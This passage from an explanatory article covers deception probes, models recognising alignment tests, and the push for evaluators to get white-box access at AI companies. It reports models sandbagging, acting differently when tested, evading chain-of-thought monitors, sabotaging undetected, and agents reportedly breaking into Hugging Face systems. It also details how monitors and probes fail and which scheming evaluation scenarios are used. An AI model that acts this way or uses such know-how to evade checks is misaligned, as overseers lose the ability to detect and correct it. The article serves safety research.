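The error was in how the team set the threshold. The code pooled the scores of all the tokens in ordinary chats and took the 99th percentile, when it should have averaged the scores within each response first. Suppose every token scores 0 in 98 chats of 100 tokens each, 2 in one chat of five tokens, and 3 in another chat of five tokens. The two short chats make up about 0.1% of the tokens, so the 99th percentile is 0. But a threshold just above 0 flags both of them, which is 2% of the chats. To flag only 1%, the threshold must be between 2 and 3, and the probe will then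 miss a deceptive response with a mean score of 1.

If deception is as rare as in the earlier example, with 100 deceptive responses in a million, the false alarms matter more than the catch rate. At a 1% false positive rate, a probe that catches 90% of the deceptive responses raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. At the corrected catch rate, it would raise 73 correct alarms and the same number of false ones.

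For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000. To show with 95% confidence that it was that low, a developer would need to test the probe on roughly 33,000 honest responses and get no false alarms, and those responses would have to resemble the ones the probe is used on in practice.

Checking the flagged responses with a second monitor would help. If it also caught 90% of deceptive responses with a 1% false positive rate, and its errors were independent of the probe's, 81 correct alarms and about 100 false ones would remain. The developer would need to run it on only about 1% of all responses. But a second monitor that reads only text would tend to dismiss cases where the transcript shows nothing wrong, and catching those cases is the main reason for using a probe.

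### Moving the cost to validation

Probes are attractive partly because researchers can use them without understanding how a model represents deception. Gerard Boxo has argued that this only postpones the work, because researchers who build a probe without that understanding will need it to check that the probe works.

Boxo builds such probes himself. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used probes that distinguished deceptive from honest arguments with more than 90% accuracy in some models. They then repeatedly removed the direction a probe had found and looked for another, finding between 20 and nearly 100 directions that encode deception, depending on the model. A high score on the original data isn't enough to tell which of these directions will still work on different data.

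Boxo thinks probes are reasonable for tasks like detecting jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety training. In those cases, people can check a probe's alarm by reading the text. For deception that leaves no trace in the text, he thinks researchers will need either a better understanding of the model's internals or better tests of its behaviour.

FAR.AI's Deception Team is more optimistic in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026). They argue that a model needs a consistent internal record of the truth to deceive strategically, and that a linear probe has no goals, so it can't collude with the model it monitors. But they agree that probes may generalise less well than language models, which start with broad knowledge of the world, and they call for better ways to validate probes. Training might also teach a model to hide information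 from a monitor, and researchers disagree about whether it would be easier to hide it from probes or from text monitors.

Cooney and colleagues found validation difficult when they built their test models. To show that a model is lying, researchers must show that it believes something other than what it says, and a method that can show this is already a kind of lie detector. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A probe that detected no lie in these models might therefore have been correct. For their own models, they relied on the reasoning text to confirm the hidden belief, which limited the test to lies that researchers could already detect by other means.

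## Models that recognise a test, and white-box work at Apollo Research

In March 2025, a month after publishing the deception probes, Goldowsky-Dill led a project that relied entirely on what models write. Apollo had noticed that some models, especially versions of Claude, sometimes realised during its scheming tests that they were being tested. The researchers called this ability and tendency to notice a test "evaluation awareness". It weakens the evidence from behavioural tests, because a model that recognises a test of honesty might act more honestly than usual. The researchers thought current models were unlikely to be using this awareness to hide anything dangerous, but saw them quickly acquiring the skills to do so.

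Apollo Research published the findings in *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it’s in alignment evaluations*, a research note it described as less rigorous than a published paper. Goldowsky-Dill ran the experiments.

### Counting mentions of a test

The team used five evaluations from Apollo's earlier research on scheming. In each, the model is an agent that has to search through files to complete a task. The files contain information about its situation, such as whether anyone is monitoring it, and show that its goal differs from what the user or developer wants. Four of the evaluations test for covert subversion by giving the model a chance to disable monitoring, copy itself over a successor, rewrite its own future instructions, or manipulate a system that ranks emails.

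The fifth tests for sandbagging. The model takes a ten-question multiple-choice test in a subject such as biology, and finds documents in which the developers say that they hope it does badly, and that they will make it unlearn what it knows if it does too well.

A second model, the grader, read each transcript, quoted any passages that showed awareness of an evaluation, and gave a verdict. The quotes made the verdicts easier to check. From a small number of transcripts, the researchers estimated that the grader's false positive rate on covert subversion was below 1%. Sandbagging was harder to grade because the scenario openly includes a biology test, and a model can mention that test without noticing that the whole scenario is an evaluation of its honesty. The original instructions led to many false alarms on sandbagging, so the team wrote separate instructions for it.

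With its reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 3.7 mentioned the evaluation in up to 33% of runs in one version of the sandbagging test, and when it did, it identified exactly what the researchers were measuring. It mentioned the evaluation less often in the covert subversion tests and never identified their real purpose. It often recognised that the situation was artificial, but took the memo about the developers' aims as a test of whether it would stick to its original goal. A model that reads the memo this way might pursue its goal more persistently, so evaluation awareness could conceivably make a model look worse as well as better.

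The team also ran the covert subversion tests on four models that did not write out their reasoning, including Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning switched off. Each model's output mentioned an evaluation in at most 1% of runs, a rate low enough that grader errors could explain it. But the models may have recognised the tests without any sign of it in their output.

For the same reason, the researchers call their count a lower bound. The share of runs in which the model mentions being tested is the share in which it recognises the test, multiplied by how often it mentions the test after recognising it. A figure of 33% could mean that Claude recognised the test in a third of runs and always mentioned it, or that it recognised the test in two thirds and mentioned it half the time.

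### Guessing what a transcript is for

The other experiment measured whether models could recognise an evaluation when asked to think about it. The researchers showed each model a transcript and asked for its best guess at why the interaction took place. They didn't ask directly whether it was an alignment evaluation, since this would have suggested the answer. A grader then sorted the guesses into alignment tests, capability tests, other artificial scenarios and real interactions.

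Sonnet 3.7 almost always identified the covert subversion transcripts as alignment tests, and the other models usually did too. They were less likely to recognise the sandbagging transcripts as such. GPT-4.5 consistently took those for tests of ability, which is how the scenario presents them. One transcript format made GPT-4.5 less likely to recognise an alignment test and the original Sonnet 3.5 more likely, so the researchers considered the measure noisy.

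A commenter suspected that the question itself still primed the models to think about evaluations, and found the counts of spontaneous mentions more convincing. Another reported unpublished work in which some models tended to think they were being tested even during real use. A high score on evaluation transcripts alone therefore doesn't show that a model can tell tests from real use, which it would need to do to behave well only in tests.

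### Whether awareness changes behaviour

The researchers thought awareness very likely influenced Claude's behaviour on the sandbagging test, but they had too little data to measure the effect. A reader asked how awareness related to Claude's scores. The researcher who replied, presumably Goldowsky-Dill, found no clear difference between aware and unaware runs. Accuracy was lower in the aware runs, but this seemed to come from a single run that hit a message limit and scored zero. In its reasoning, Claude seemed to lean towards honesty after recognising the test, but it sometimes reconsidered or ran out of room to reason before it had worked out the right answer.

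Apollo and OpenAI later tested the effect directly by editing the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports that the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed reasoning about evaluations, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted it. This is better evidence than a comparison of runs with and without mentions of evaluation, because an obviously artificial scenario could affect both a model's suspicions and its behaviour. The true effect may be larger, since o3 could still have recognised the test after the researchers deleted the words.

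### Reading the reasoning and probing it

In the Sonnet note, Goldowsky-Dill and his colleagues recommended that developers examine their models' chains of thought during safety tests, for example with automated monitors, and share that reasoning with outside evaluators. They did not recommend probes, which Apollo could not have used on Claude without Anthropic's help because Anthropic does not release the model's weights.

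Goldowsky-Dill, however, commented that he had no up-to-date numbers on probing the chain of thought but expected it to help mildly, at least in the insider trading scenario. He thought it could matter more with "neuralese", in which a model reasons in its activations instead of in words. A probe would still have activations to work on when there is no text to monitor. But researchers would lose the text that Cooney and colleagues relied on to confirm what their models believed, which would make it harder to label training examples and check the probe.

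### Reasoning that reveals less

By 2026, developers had reported evaluation awareness in many models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark. Apollo measured how often OpenAI's models mentioned alignment evaluations in their reasoning. According to the news site Forkast, the rate was 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July. Forkast also reports that Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra, released in September, when the model used high reasoning effort.

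The fall from 43% to 16% is hard to interpret because Sol might have been less aware of the test than GPT-5.5, or just as aware but less likely to write it down. For example, if both models recognised the test in half of the samples, we would see the same figures if GPT-5.5 mentioned it in 86% of those samples and Sol in only 32%.

White-box methods could help distinguish these cases. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview mentioned an evaluation in 0.8% of cases. Using probes and a tool that puts activations into words, Anthropic also found unmentioned awareness in 6.5%. Apollo Research cites this as an early example of what deeper access could reveal. However, the model's written output cannot confirm the higher figure. Like the deception probe, a probe for evaluation awareness may respond to text that resembles a test, even if the model has not concluded that it is being tested.

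Anthropic also suppressed the internal representations linked to evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview and an earlier model, and saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. This suggests that the representations affect behaviour rather than just accompany test-like text, though suppressing them could also disrupt the model in other ways.

The case for looking beyond the text became stronger in September 2026. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors, it could sandbag, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected.

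OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. In its other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hid messages inside innocent-looking reasoning, and took this to mean that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. A few days later, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to caution that not observing failures does not establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should consider the results alongside the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

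Astra still reasons in words, not in the neuralese that Goldowsky-Dill had in mind, but a probe might help where the model leaves things out of its text. OpenAI concluded that it was important to develop ways of auditing alignment beyond the chain of thought. One alternative is to monitor only the model's actions, which Forkast notes was easier with Astra than with Sol.

### Interpretability at Apollo

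Apollo planned white-box evaluations before it published either the probes or the Sonnet note. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (December 2024) described detecting deception in language-model agents as its applied interpretability project. Preliminary results suggested that probes were not reliable enough alone but could be one layer in a "defence in depth", in which several imperfect safeguards make up for each other's failures. Apollo still wanted white-box evaluations to become a useful and "eventually required" tool for assessing safety.

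Apollo was also working on a new method for breaking a network's weights into simple parts, because it considered existing interpretability methods flawed. Its evaluations team had found that several leading models were capable of scheming. Apollo could therefore no longer argue in general that models were safe because they were incapable of scheming, and it recommended monitoring the most capable models' chains of thought. The advice in the Sonnet note continued this policy.

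A philanthropic donor asked Apollo to propose a programme to support interpretability research. To prepare the proposal, Lee Sharkey, who led Apollo's interpretability team, surveyed the field with researchers from many organisations, and Goldowsky-Dill co-wrote the resulting review. Sharkey and colleagues count monitoring among interpretability's practical uses and think progress could give greater assurance about how AI systems behave. But they caution that probes detect correlations, so a probe can show that activations contain information about deception without showing that the model uses it. They conclude that the field needs better methods and a clearer idea of how to apply them to particular goals.

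By May 2026, Apollo's priorities had changed. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) names three areas of work: monitoring, governance and the science of scheming. In its work on scheming, Apollo studies whether future models will scheme and whether training against it will fail. Evaluations of current models are now a second priority, since they can't show what the next generation will do. The monitoring team builds tools to catch coding agents that leak secrets, exceed their instructions or undermine oversight. Apollo asks how to detect models that game their oversight as chains of thought become less readable and less faithful, but the update names no interpretability programme.

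Apollo does not seem to have published an account of what happened to its interpretability team. At least two of its researchers have left, but their moves don't establish when or why the team ended. Lee Sharkey works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, where his team works on methods for decomposing a network's weights, according to *Lee Sharkey*, a profile by the research training programme MATS. Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of the deception-probe paper, moved to FAR.AI and then to Google DeepMind, according to FAR.AI's *Stefan Heimersheim*.

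Apollo still supports white-box evaluations. A week after the May update, Apollo Research and AVERI, an organisation that works on auditing AI companies, argued that outside evaluators need access to activations, and that developers should grant it by default wherever there is reason to suspect sandbagging or evaluation awareness, even if the model rarely mentions being in a test. If a developer can suppress a model's awareness of evaluations internally, they argued, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already expects a developer's own evaluators to have access to activations where appropriate, and Apollo and AVERI wanted outside evaluators to have equivalent access.

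### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In September 2026, Apollo Research went further and called for evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. It argued that testing a finished model could not have caught the behaviour that led OpenAI agents to break into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face that summer, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged this kind of access that month. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, Goodfire and two other organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy and safety, quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. They will examine whether training encouraged such behaviour, whether strong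 tests bring it out, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

For the first stage, OpenAI promises access to selected models and training checkpoints (versions saved during training), relevant training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems and some of its researchers. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that Apollo will see relevant code and the available reasoning from reinforcement learning runs. Apollo will also be able to query checkpoints. OpenAI may withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, but not simply because it is unfavourable.

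None of these descriptions mentions activations. Access to checkpoints and testing tools could include the models' internals, but query access would normally provide only outputs. OpenAI assigned the analysis of model internals to Goodfire, whose interpretability researchers will help monitor and debug training.

The agreement also disappointed some people who wanted employee-level access. Mikita Balesni, who worked on the Sonnet note and later joined OpenAI, wrote after leaving the company that outside assessors had been negotiating over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access. Without access to activations, Apollo could still test whether OpenAI's text monitors detect subversion that appears in a model's reasoning, but it would struggle to measure how much subversion they miss when the reasoning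 doesn't mention it.
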